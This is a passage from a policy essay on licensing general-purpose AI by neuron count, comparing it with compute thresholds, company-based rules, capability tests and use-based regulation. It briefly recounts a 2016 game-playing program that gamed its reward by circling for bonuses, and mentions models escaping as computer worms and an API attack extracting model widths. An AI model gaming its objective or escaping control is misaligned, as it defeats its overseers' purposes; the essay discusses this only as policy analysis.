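A regulator could also write down which existing systems should need a licence and which should not, then look for the number that makes the fewest mistakes. The ten systems from the earlier comparison, five general and five narrow, give these results under the draft definition:

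| Cap | General systems missed | Narrow systems caught | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 million | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 100 million | 5 | 0 | 5 |

No cap classifies all ten systems correctly, because some narrow systems have more neurons than some general ones. The translator NLLB-200 has 12.9 million neurons and the small chatbot Qwen3-0.6B has 172,000, so any cap high enough to exempt the translator also exempts the chatbot. The cap must be below 172,000 to cover every general system, but it then also covers the protein model ESM3, NLLB-200 and Anthropic's autoencoder. Exempting every narrow system requires a cap of at least 34 million, which also exempts every general system except DeepSeek-V3.

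A cap of 100,000 neurons produces the fewest errors on this list, but half of the systems listed are general-purpose. In practice, narrow systems are much more common, and many may have between 100,000 and 10 million neurons. Suppose the regulator adds 20 narrow systems with between 100,000 and 1 million neurons and nine with between 1 million and 10 million. The cap of 100,000 would then produce 32 errors, the cap of 1 million would produce 13, and the two higher caps would still produce five each. The best number depends on who writes the list, and companies would lobby over what goes on it.

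### Weighing the two kinds of error

Counting errors treats a needless licence for a translator as equal to a missed system that helps someone attack a power grid. The alternative is to put a price on each. Suppose that a needless licence costs $1 million in fees, staff time and delay, and take the longer list of 39 systems. The table shows the total cost, in millions of dollars, for four assumptions about the harm from each general system that the cap misses:

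| Cap | Missed | Needlessly licensed | $0.5 million per miss | $3 million | $10 million | $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 million | 1 | 12 | 12.5 | 15 | 22 | 42 |
| 10 million | 3 | 2 | 3.5 | 11 | 32 | 92 |
| 100 million | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 15 | 50 | 150 |

Which of the four caps is cheapest depends on the assumed cost of a miss. The cheapest cap is 100 million neurons if a miss costs less than $1 million, 10 million neurons if it costs between $1 million and $5 million, 1 million neurons if it costs between $5 million and $20 million, and 100,000 neurons if it costs more than that.

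The harm from a miss is very uncertain. Suppose a missed system could cause a $100 billion disaster that a licence would have prevented. If the chance of this is one in a million, the expected cost is $100,000 and the best cap is 100 million neurons. If the chance is one in 10,000, the expected cost is $10 million and the best cap is 1 million neurons. If it is one in 1,000, the best cap is 100,000 neurons. Experts on AI disagree about the chance by at least a factor of 1,000.

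The example also assumes that all misses are equally bad. A regulator might consider missing Qwen3-0.6B much less serious than missing Llama 3.1 405B. This would favour higher caps only if danger rises with neuron count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has fewer neurons than Llama 3.1 405B but can solve most of the problems in a difficult mathematics competition.

Regulators in other industries also start from the harm, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes limits they have set directly on risk. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million.

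For AI, a regulator would first choose a risk, such as the chance that criminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage, and decide how large an increase is tolerable. This requires weighing harms against benefits, deciding how much safety measures may cost, and choosing how to treat uncertainty. The regulator would then work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to decide cases alone, but would use them to help set limits on capabilities, and would use training compute only as an initial filter. A neuron cap also requires translating capabilities into a number of neurons, which is the least reliable step.

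### Is any number arbitrary?

Critics have called compute thresholds arbitrary. As SecurityWeek reported, the venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if 10^26 FLOP turned out to be the size of model needed to cure cancer. The computer scientist Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, argued that there was "no clear scientific support" for using such metrics as proxies for risk.

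Horowitz's objection applies to any limit, though less to a licence than to a ban. Hooker questions whether the quantity measures the right thing.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, responded to the general charge of arbitrariness in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on California's draft AI policy report. They wrote that a speed limit of 65 miles per hour rather than 66 is somewhat arbitrary, but that governments set such limits anyway. Most characteristics vary continuously, so a rule that applies only to some cases has to draw a line somewhere. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the same institute, borrows a similar example from the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer. "Speed Limit 55" is easier to follow and enforce than "drive safely", even though some people drive safely at 60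 and others dangerously at 50.

This is a good answer to anyone who asks why the cap is 10 million and not 11 million. It doesn't answer objections like Hooker's, because speed is physically tied to danger much more closely than neuron count is to capability. A car at 66 miles per hour has about 3% more kinetic energy than the same car at 65, so the exact limit matters little. Two AI systems with equal numbers of neurons can differ enormously in what they can do. The comparison with speed limits therefore supports a neuron cap only as far as neuron count tracks generality, which it does poorly.

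Arnold and Bernardo also point out that changing the threshold is often a poor way to exempt people the rule wasn't meant to cover. They suggest explicit exceptions, lighter duties for some groups, and a process for exempting particular models. An exception for interpretability tools, for example, would spare Anthropic's autoencoder without changing the threshold.

### Small models keep improving

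A number that sorts systems well this year may not do so next year. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much capability developers were getting from each parameter. They trained small reference models, the largest with 828 million parameters, and used them together with existing open models to estimate how test scores rise with size. A model's "capability density" is the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score, divided by the model's actual parameter count. A 2-billion-parameter model that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

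Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open models, using five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. MiniCPM, a model with 2.4 billion parameters released in February 2024, did about as well as Mistral-7B, which came out four months earlier and has almost three times as many parameters.

The fall in neurons is slower. If developers shrink a transformer's width and depth in the same proportion, the number of neurons changes as the two-thirds power of the number of parameters. The reference models roughly follow this rule: the largest has 158 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 27 times as many hidden units, and the rule predicts 29. If the parameters needed for a given score halve every 3.3 months, the neurons needed halve about every five months. To keep covering models of the same ability, a cap of 10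 million would have to fall like this:

| Time since the law passed | Cap needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 million |
| 1 year | 1.9 million |
| 2 years | 360,000 |
| 3 years | 68,000 |
| 4 years | 13,000 |

After four years the cap would be about the size of VGG-16, the 2014 photograph classifier. The trend may well slow before then, and some of the gains on tests probably come from training on similar questions. But even at half the speed, the trend would take the cap to 1.9 million in two years.

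The more recent *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models on factual knowledge and found that scores for models of a given size hardly changed over time. If the density trend applied to facts, they would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. Developers have found ways to get better reasoning out of each parameter, but not to store more facts in it. A neuron cap would therefore limit what an exempt model knows for longer than it limits how well the model reasons. Developers could partly make up for this by connecting the model to a database, which would add no neurons.

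Models that run on ordinary hardware are improving too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that a single gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautioned that the real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests. Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B can both run on such a card with 4-bit weights, and both have fewer than 10 million neurons.

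Compressing an existing large model is less of a threat to the cap. Xiao and colleagues found that the usual methods of pruning and distillation mostly produce models with a lower density than the originals. The number would need revising mainly because of newly trained models.

### Britain's horsepower tax

Designers also respond to whatever a law counts. From 1910 until the end of 1946, Britain taxed cars by a horsepower formula that used the dimensions of the engine's cylinders. Anders Ditlev Clausager traces its history in the Society of Automotive Historians' *Automotive History Review* (2015). The Royal Automobile Club had devised the formula in 1906 to help buyers compare cars:

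horsepower = D² × N ÷ 2.5,

where D is the bore (the width of a cylinder in inches) and N is the number of cylinders. It left out the stroke, which is the distance the piston travels. That was reasonable at the time, because most cylinders were nearly as wide as the stroke was long. The formula also assumed a fixed piston speed.

From 1921, owners paid £1 a year per horsepower, with fractions usually rounded up. The Ford Model T had four cylinders with a bore of 3.75 inches and a stroke of 4 inches, which gives

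3.75² × 4 ÷ 2.5 = 22.5 horsepower,

or £23 a year. Suppose a designer narrowed the cylinders to 3.25 inches and lengthened the stroke to 5.3 inches. The engine would have the same capacity, but the formula would give 16.9 horsepower and a tax of £17.

British engines did change in this way. According to Clausager, the average British stroke was 1.12 times the bore in 1907, 1.37 in 1911 and 1.52 in 1924. Sir Peter Bennett, a member of parliament whose companies made car parts, told the Commons in 1947 that engineers had "designed round a fixed bore" (Hansard (1947)). They lengthened the stroke, raised the compression and increased engine speeds from about 1,800 to 3,000 revolutions per minute. They also made engines of 11.9 and 9.5 horsepower to stay just under 12 and 10.

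*What is the Ideal Stroke-Bore Ratio?* (Brockington, 1951) gives a pre-war average stroke-bore ratio of about 1.44 for Britain and 1.27 for the Continent. The original Volkswagen, with a bore wider than its stroke, would have been taxed on 13 horsepower in Britain, where a typical engine of similar capacity was taxed on 8.

Historians disagree about how much else the tax explains. Clausager cites Roy Church, who rejected the idea that it created the small British car and noted that French and German engines were similar. Clausager replies that France and Germany also taxed engines in the 1920s, by capacity. William Plowden thought the tax was already basic to British manufacturers' strategy by 1920. George Maxcy and Aubrey Silberston concluded that it almost certainly encouraged narrow cylinders, long strokes and smaller engines. The evidence is stronger for the shape of engines than for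 the size of cars, which also depended on incomes and the price of petrol.

A neuron cap would similarly count one dimension of a network. Developers could build wider, shallower networks, as car designers lengthened the stroke. Better training methods would raise performance without changing the count, as higher engine speeds did. The tax affected every car, whereas a cap would mainly influence developers near the limit, though a licence could cost them far more than £6 a year.

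British engineers learned to get round the formula with small, fast engines, and Bennett said that aircraft designers later used this knowledge. Under a neuron cap, developers would similarly learn to get more capability out of fewer neurons, which would make the cap less effective.

By 1945 the formula had few defenders left. The chancellor, Hugh Dalton, told the Commons that the cylinder bore "has no friends" (Hansard (1945)). The formula had lasted partly because it raised money and kept out American cars, whose wide cylinders attracted a high tax. One MP said in 1944 that it gave British manufacturers "magnificent protection" (Hansard (1944)). The government switched to engine capacity for new cars in 1947 and to a flat rate in 1948. Even so, Motor Sport's *A taxation anomaly which survived the budget* found in 1965 that a few very small pre-1947 cars still got a discount based on the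 old formula.

Japan's fuel economy targets, which were less strict for heavier cars, are a more recent and better measured case. In *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, Ito and Sallee (2018) looked for unusual clusters of cars at the weights where the target changed. They found that carmakers had responded by making about one car in ten heavier, by 110 kg on average.

### When a proxy fails its purpose

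*The Governance Misspecification Problem* uses the term "governance misspecification" for a legal rule's unsuccessful reliance on a proxy. The term comes from AI research. In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, expecting it to try to win races. The program learned to score more by circling to collect the same bonuses repeatedly, crashing into other boats as it went. A law is misspecified in a similar sense if people can obey it, or officials can enforce it, without achieving its purpose.

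The US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 shows how quickly this can happen. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common, and required makers of digital recording devices to pay royalties. But the law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court held that the law didn't cover a device that copied only from hard drives. It recognised that any manufacturer could now avoid the Act by passing music through a computer. The draft definition of an artificial neuron has a similar gap, since a language model that multiplies weighted sums without applying a non-linear function can have no neurons under that definition.

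The 1967 Outer Space Treaty prohibited placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a circuit, so they were never legally "in orbit". A 1979 agreement banned these missiles too.

Other laws have covered too much. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* recounts that in 2011 Nevada defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that it included cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to replace the law to avoid effectively banning most new models. Read literally, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act made it a crime to use an employer's computer for personal reasons against company policy, and courts took years to narrow it.

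Changes in technology can also make a good compute or neuron threshold inaccurate. As computing gets cheaper, more harmless systems cross the threshold, and as methods improve, more of the dangerous ones stay below it.

The article's simplest remedy is to use fewer proxies. The Sherman Act, the basis of US competition law, for example, directly prohibits agreements that restrain trade. But an equivalent rule for AI would need a definition of general-purpose AI, which the neuron count was supposed to make unnecessary. The other remedies are to state the law's purpose in its text, review regularly whether the proxy still serves that purpose, and update the rule quickly.

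A purpose clause could help a court decide doubtful cases, such as whether a layer used many times counts only once, but it couldn't do much about a system that is plainly under the limit. The court in the Rio case knew its reading would defeat the Act's purpose and still followed the text.

### Ways to change the number

A fixed schedule is the most predictable way to update a cap. If the law halved the cap every five months, for example, developers could plan years ahead. David Dalrymple's proposal for limiting compute includes a schedule that raises the thresholds a little every day. For neurons, it is debatable whether the cap should rise or fall. A schedule also depends on a forecast. If small models stopped improving in the second year, a cap that kept halving would soon require licences for photograph classifiers.

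An expert body could lower the cap after a breakthrough in training, or raise it if regulators were spending their time on translation systems. Arnold and Bernardo identify three worries about letting officials update a threshold: companies may face sudden changes, an agency may extend the law far beyond what legislators intended, and it may lack the knowledge to choose well. They recommend reviews at predictable intervals, a purpose clause that limits future changes, and a designated updater with enough data, money and expert advice. These measures address the worries but make updates slower.

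The body could have an advisory role, or the legislature could let a regulator change the number. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its compute threshold through delegated acts. In the United States, a regulator must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and wait 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. It can sometimes skip these steps for good cause or issue an interim rule that applies at once. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia modified its chips to comply. A year later the department issued an interim rule that covered the modified chips, and it took effect within a week (*The Governance Misspecification Problem*). Nvidia had been able to sell the modified chips until then. At the rate Xiao and colleagues found, a neuron cap could become five times too high within a year.

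An expiry date would make the legislature itself reconsider the rule. Without one, the horsepower formula lasted for decades after it stopped fitting modern engines, and the government repeatedly raised the limits on computer exports instead of replacing the measure. But a divided legislature could let the law lapse while the risk remains, and companies that prefer no rule could end it by delaying a single vote.

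None of these methods works well on models that are already public. If the cap fell from 10 million to 2 million, a developer could not recall every copy of an exempt model with 5 million neurons. The lower number would affect only later training and releases. A regulator that expects rapid progress therefore has a reason to start low, since raising a cap that proves too strict is easier than retrieving a released model.

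The regulator would also need some way of noticing that the number had failed. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that replacing each failed measure with a better one leaves regulators always catching up, and that oversight should be able to detect when its own instruments are becoming less accurate. For a neuron cap, that could mean testing a sample of exempt and licensed systems every year and counting the errors. A clause that combines these methods might read:

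> The purpose of this limit is to bring general-purpose AI under public oversight while leaving narrow AI free. Each year the regulator must test a sample of systems above and below the limit and publish how many narrow systems it found above it and how many general-purpose systems it found below it. The regulator may then change the limit by no more than a factor of ten in a year, with three months' notice. The limit expires after four years unless the legislature renews it.

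A factor of ten leaves room for the fivefold yearly fall that the density trend implies. The annual test would take the most work, because the regulator would have to judge how general each sampled system is. But it would have to do this for only perhaps a few dozen systems a year, rather than for every developer who wants to know whether the law applies.

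## Licensing in practice and the alternatives to a neuron count

A yearly test of a few dozen systems could show whether a cap still serves its purpose, but the regulator would also have to apply the cap to each new model. That requires someone to report the model's neuron count at a set time and someone else to be able to check it.

### From a design to a licence

Suppose a company plans a language model with 120 layers, a width of 16,384 and 45,000 hidden units in each layer. The layers are gated, so the draft definition counts each unit twice:

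120 × 45,000 × 2 = 10.8 million neurons.

The company knows this figure as soon as it settles the design, and under the draft rule it must get a licence before training starts. The weights don't exist at that point, so the regulator has nothing to count and has to rely on the company's declaration. The declaration should list the layers, the size of each table of weights and the non-linear function that follows each table.

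The regulator can predict the finished model's size from the declaration. Each layer has three feed-forward tables of 16,384 by 45,000 weights and four attention tables of 16,384 by 16,384, for a total of 3.29 billion weights. The 120 layers hold 394 billion weights, which take up 789 gigabytes at 16 bits each. If the company later produces a file of 1,200 gigabytes at the same precision, it has probably added layers or widened them.

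Once training ends, an inspector can check the count. Common file formats for weights list every table's name and shape, and here the list should show 240 tables with 45,000 rows. The names could be misleading, so the inspector should also run the model. A short script can record every non-linear function that the program applies to one token, and how many numbers go into it. In a mixture of experts, one token leaves some experts idle. One token in DeepSeek-V3 would reveal only 1.1 million of its 30.6 million hidden units, so the inspector would have to add the idle experts from the list of tables.

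The inspector must also confirm that customers are using the model that was inspected. The inspector can send identical questions to the public service and the inspected copy, then compare the probabilities each gives to the next token. If the weights are the same, the probabilities will match except for small differences between processors. This test could miss a second network that the service uses only for difficult questions, so the inspector would also need to see the company's servers.

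These checks cover only companies that apply for a licence. A developer that counted each gated pair once would get 5.4 million neurons, conclude that its model was exempt and not apply. Websites that host publicly downloadable models could run the count automatically and flag the large ones. But nobody outside the company would notice the mistake in a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

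### What outsiders can learn about a closed model

Outsiders can sometimes work out part of a closed model's design. In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind found the widths of several OpenAI models by using OpenAI's paid service. In its last step, a language model turns a list of numbers into a score for every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 or more. The length of that list is the model's width. Each score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the list, so the team could collect a few thousand sets of scores and calculate how many independent numbers had produced them. Two small models, ada and babbage, were 1,024 and 2,048 wide, and the attack on them cost less than $20. OpenAI then changed its service to make the method harder to use.

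A model's width alone doesn't determine its neuron count. A standard transformer 2,048 wide has 196,608 hidden units if it has 24 layers and twice as many if it has 48. A service's speed and price give a rough idea of how much arithmetic each token takes, but in a mixture-of-experts model that arithmetic involves only the active units.

While a model is being trained, outsiders can check its training compute more easily than its neuron count. Heim and Koessler point out that a firm that rents out computing power can verify how much a customer used without seeing the model's architecture or data. No third party has a similar way to check a neuron count.

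### Two licensing schemes

*Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security License Requirements*, an unsigned and undated policy paper, proposes a licence at each of three stages. It treats the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model and a US government consultation on AI accountability as recent events, which places it in 2023. The three stages are:

1. Gathering a large number of AI chips, for example more than 1,000. The owner must have adequate cybersecurity and report large training runs.
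2. Training a model with more than, for example, 10^27 "bit operations". The developer must use methods that make the model less likely to help with weapons or to escape as a computer worm.
3. Releasing a powerful model, after an independent evaluation. The paper suggests size as a simple test of which models need this licence, and mentions that a few dozen models then had more than 100 billion parameters.

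The paper doesn't define a bit operation. If an operation on 16-bit numbers counts as 16 bit operations, the second threshold is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

The order of the stages follows from how easily models spread. Anyone can upload a finished model anonymously, so control has to begin before training ends, and a developer with unregistered chips could train in secret. The finished model is large however it was trained, so the third stage catches developers who got past the first two, perhaps by training a model in segments that each stay below the compute threshold.

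This is a good reason to measure size at release, but it doesn't favour neurons over parameters. An inspector can read a parameter count from the weight file without the program. A threshold of 100 billion parameters would cover GPT-3 and DeepSeek-V3. It would miss Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, as would a cap of 10 million neurons.

The paper would set lighter conditions for developers that keep their weights private, because they can still correct the model later. When weights are published, the paper would require a licence only for the first release. People can then modify the model at home and share the results, and the paper concedes that a licence requirement for each new version would be unenforceable.

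The New York State Legislature's *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (bill A3356) would require a licence for "high-risk" systems regardless of their size. These include systems designed to influence healthcare, guide vehicles, score credit, run infrastructure or assist decisions in any government agency. Many of these systems are narrow, so a hospital program with a few hundred neurons could need a licence under A3356 even though a neuron cap would exempt it.

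A3356 also applies later than a neuron cap. For most systems, the duty begins once they are in active use, so a developer could finish training a very capable model before the state knew about it. The exception is autonomous weapons, whose developers must notify New York's secretary of state before starting work. The secretary can order them to stop.

Under A3356, the secretary would periodically review each licensed system's source code and could make binding recommendations. A licensee would need written consent to add a function or change how the system makes decisions, although no reply within 30 business days would normally count as approval. Minor updates would need no consent. Reviewing a complete rewrite could take 180 business days.

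These provisions refer to source code, which is a poor fit for neural networks. Retraining a model can change every decision it makes without changing its source code or neuron count. A regulator that wanted to know about retraining would have to ask about changes to the weights.

### Compute thresholds and their critics

Heim and Koessler rated 11 possible triggers for regulation, in what they call a first pass. Five of the ratings bear on the choice here:

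| Measure | Link with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of getting round it | Known before training? | How often it needs updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Low to medium | High | Medium | Yes | Medium |
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes | Medium |
| Capability tests | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No | Medium |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No | High |
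| Applications | High for some risks, low for others | Medium | Medium | Sometimes | Low |

Parameter count scores lower than compute on how hard the rule is to get around, because developers can prune parameters, or add them through a mixture of experts, without much effect on capability. A neuron count would probably score lower still, because developers can also reduce it by making the network wider and shallower.

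Several laws already regulate AI models by training compute. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

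Cravath describes the American equivalents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers general models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and adds duties for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, used the same computing threshold but covered only models whose computing cost more than $100 million, along with models distilled from them. US Treasury rules prohibit certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI systems above 10^25 FLOP, or 10^24 for systems trained mainly on biological sequences. None of these laws requires developers to get a licence before training.

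The main criticism of compute thresholds is that they measure only one input to a model, and that the link between this input and danger is weakening. Cravath gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that did about as well as comparable transformers despite training on less than a sixth as many tokens. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that learned to reason at length before answering. It does better on many tasks when given more time, without further training. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, though its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

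They also ask what counts as training when a developer uses one model to write data for another, restarts a failed run, or tries a technique that brings no improvement. If future models keep learning while in use, all the computing needed to run them might count. States could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be over the threshold in one state and under it in another.

A neuron count would avoid these accounting questions, since it doesn't depend on how many runs failed or who wrote the data. But it would not solve the o1 problem, because a model has the same number of neurons whether it reasons for an hour or answers at once.

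The two measures also create different incentives near the threshold. Cravath worries that developers will stop training just below a compute threshold and release models with errors that more training would have corrected. Under a neuron cap, developers would have a reason to train a smaller network for longer. That would probably make the models more reliable but also more capable, and they would still be exempt from licensing.

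Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk. It correlates with a model's prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk, but each link is imperfect. They defend it as a first filter that picks out the few models worth a closer look and places little burden on everyone else. Regulators in other fields use similar filters. For instance, the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

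They argue, however, that a crude measure should trigger cheap, provisional duties, such as notifying the government or testing the model, and that costly requirements should depend on better evidence. This makes a neuron cap harder to justify, because a licence is a costly requirement and a neuron count is probably cruder than compute. By this reasoning, exceeding 10 million neurons should at most oblige a developer to report the model and test it.

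### Neurons and compute on the same systems

The ten systems from the earlier comparison offer a rough test of the two measures. Two of them are autoencoders whose training compute is not public. For the other eight, the table uses published figures or the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and for mixtures of experts it counts only the active parameters:

| System | Use | Neurons, draft definition | Training compute (FLOP) |
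|---|---|---|---|
| DLRM | Adverts | 3,700 | Below 10^18 |
| NLLB-200 | Translation | 12.9 million | Below 10^23 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | General | 172,000 | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | General | 9.44 million | 7 × 10^23 |
| ESM3 | Proteins | 7.08 million | 1 × 10^24 |
| Gemma 3 27B | General | 2.67 million | 2 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | General | 61.2 million | 3 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | General | 13.4 million | 4 × 10^25 |

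A threshold of 10^23 FLOP misclassifies one of these eight systems, by including ESM3. The best neuron cap, about 100,000, misclassifies two, and a cap of 10 million misclassifies four. The compute threshold is more accurate here mainly because developers train general models on far more data, which a neuron count doesn't measure.

Eight hand-picked systems are weak evidence, and 10^23 FLOP is a low threshold that more narrow models will cross as computing gets cheaper. The thresholds in force are also much higher, because they are meant to identify the most powerful models. Of the eight systems, only Llama 3.1 405B exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and none reaches 10^26.

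### Hard caps on computation

Some proposals would forbid training above a certain amount of compute. In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre suggests limits on the total computation behind a model's output and on how fast the model runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban training above one threshold and regulate it above a lower one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar agreement led by the United States and China.

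| Proposal | Forbidden | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the Future Human | Above 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP per second in use | Reporting above 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Miotti | Above 10^24 FLOP | Safety rules above 10^21 FLOP |
| Scher and colleagues | Above 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP |

The thousandfold gap between the bans reflects different aims. Aguirre wants to stop a runaway to superintelligence and would manage other powerful models through liability and licences. Scher and colleagues want to halt progress in general AI while letting people keep using existing models. Under their agreement, nobody could train another model like Gemma 3 27B or DeepSeek-V3.

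A network with 490 billion parameters needs about 10^12 operations for each token, so a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second would allow it to produce about 100 million tokens a second. That limits how many copies can work together and how much reasoning they can do in a day. A neuron cap doesn't restrict speed, so it would apply equally to a network that produces ten tokens a second and one of the same size that produces 100 million.

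Licensing by compute is also easier to enforce because compute depends on scarce physical objects. Scher and colleagues would allow no more than the equivalent of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. An H100 does about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% of full speed, 16 of them would take 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24. Inspectors can look for chips through sales records and electricity use, but they have to find a model before they can count its neurons.

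Compute rules still need careful drafting. Miotti's treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Read literally, the treaty would not count most of that arithmetic, a problem that a neuron count avoids because it doesn't depend on numerical precision.

It does have a problem of scale. If a developer keeps a transformer's proportions fixed and uses 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of parameters grows with the square root of compute. The number of neurons grows with the two-thirds power of the number of parameters, and so with the cube root of compute. With GPT-3's proportions, the thresholds convert as follows:

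| Training compute (FLOP) | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 10^24 | 3.1 million |
| 10^25 | 6.6 million |
| 10^26 | 14 million |
| 10^27 | 31 million |

A cap of 10 million neurons corresponds to about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, between the European and American thresholds. But small disagreements about the neuron count produce large differences in compute. If an inspector counts both sums in a gated pair, the count doubles, which is equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute. By contrast, a 10% error in measuring compute changes the equivalent neuron count by only 3%.

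Aguirre deals with narrow AI separately from his caps. He would impose strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they were not careless, on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and capability. A developer could avoid this liability by showing that its system lacks one of these qualities. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. Scher and colleagues would also make explicit exceptions for safe, narrow uses, including self-driving cars.

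### Rules for large developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan would use characteristics of the company to decide whom to regulate. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of general AI in the past calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with financial regulation because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that was safe when it left the factory usually stays safe, so regulators approve the drug, but a bank's actions can make its products dangerous overnight.

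A company-based rule can address dangers that don't come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a valuable training method from foreign spies, or hire someone who sabotages its safety tests. It might also combine a capable model that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology with a weaker model that has it. A neuron count would miss these dangers, though an aggregation rule might cover the last one.

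Spending is fairly easy to audit, and companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models. The rule also exempts a small firm that makes crack detectors, whatever network it uses. But the definition still depends on how general a model is meant to be. It applies only to research aimed at models that can do "a wide range of intellectual tasks", so a large company with both narrow and general projects would have to decide which spending counts.

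A company could also build a dangerous model for less than $1 billion. DeepSeek put the computing cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, salaries and chip purchases, but it shows how little one strong model can cost to train. A neuron cap of 10 million would cover DeepSeek-V3 whoever trained it.

### Capability tests and a two-page form

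Tests of what a model can do are more closely linked to risk than any count, but they are hard to run well and the results come late. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that if dangerous abilities triggered regulation, developers would have a reason not to look for them. That would be especially harmful now, because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Licensing by neuron count doesn't give developers this reason to avoid testing.

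The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a detailed bill drafted by an American advocacy group, combines tests with a compute threshold. It would create a federal agency to issue permits for advanced AI. The blogger thezvi goes through the bill section by section in *RTFB*. Systems trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would initially be free of restrictions. Above that, a developer would have to register its training plan and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any listed benchmark, it would be classed as "high concern" and training would have to stop. Such models would need four separate permits, for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment.

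The bill would let developers of certain narrow AI systems use a fast-track form of less than two pages. These systems include self-driving cars, navigation, fraud detection, recommendation engines, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. When a critic in Reason magazine claimed that the bill would regulate harmless systems, the Center for AI Policy's *Letter to the editor of Reason magazine* responded that the bill explicitly exempts weather models.

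A short form like this would make a neuron cap much cheaper for developers of narrow systems. In the earlier example with 39 systems, each needless licence cost $1 million, and the lowest cap became the cheapest choice only if a missed general system cost more than $20 million. If developers of narrow systems could file a form for $10,000, the $20 million threshold would fall to $200,000. The regulator could then set a low cap that covered many translation and protein models, and quickly release those models from licensing.

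General systems could also escape licensing this way. thezvi objects that the list depends on what a system is for, while the danger depends on what the underlying model can do. For example, a company could fine-tune a powerful language model to recommend films and submit the short form. The form would need a question about whether the developer started from a general-purpose model, and an inspector would need to check some of the answers. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* page lists a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which sets testing requirements for advanced systems.

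### Rules on use

The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, opposed any rule based on a model's size. He compared it with regulating electric motors by horsepower. A 100-horsepower motor that drives a car can do more damage than a 2-horsepower motor that drives a blender, but either could power a dangerous medical device or equipment in a bioweapons laboratory. Governments therefore regulate medical devices and weapons, and Ng thinks they should likewise regulate AI by its uses. He would also set stricter requirements for applications with 100 million users than for those with 100.

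His comparison is persuasive for harms that depend on how a system is used. A credit-scoring program can discriminate whether it has 400 neurons or 40 million. Rules on use also last longer, since lending and medicine change more slowly than network designs. They also leave narrow systems with harmless uses unregulated.

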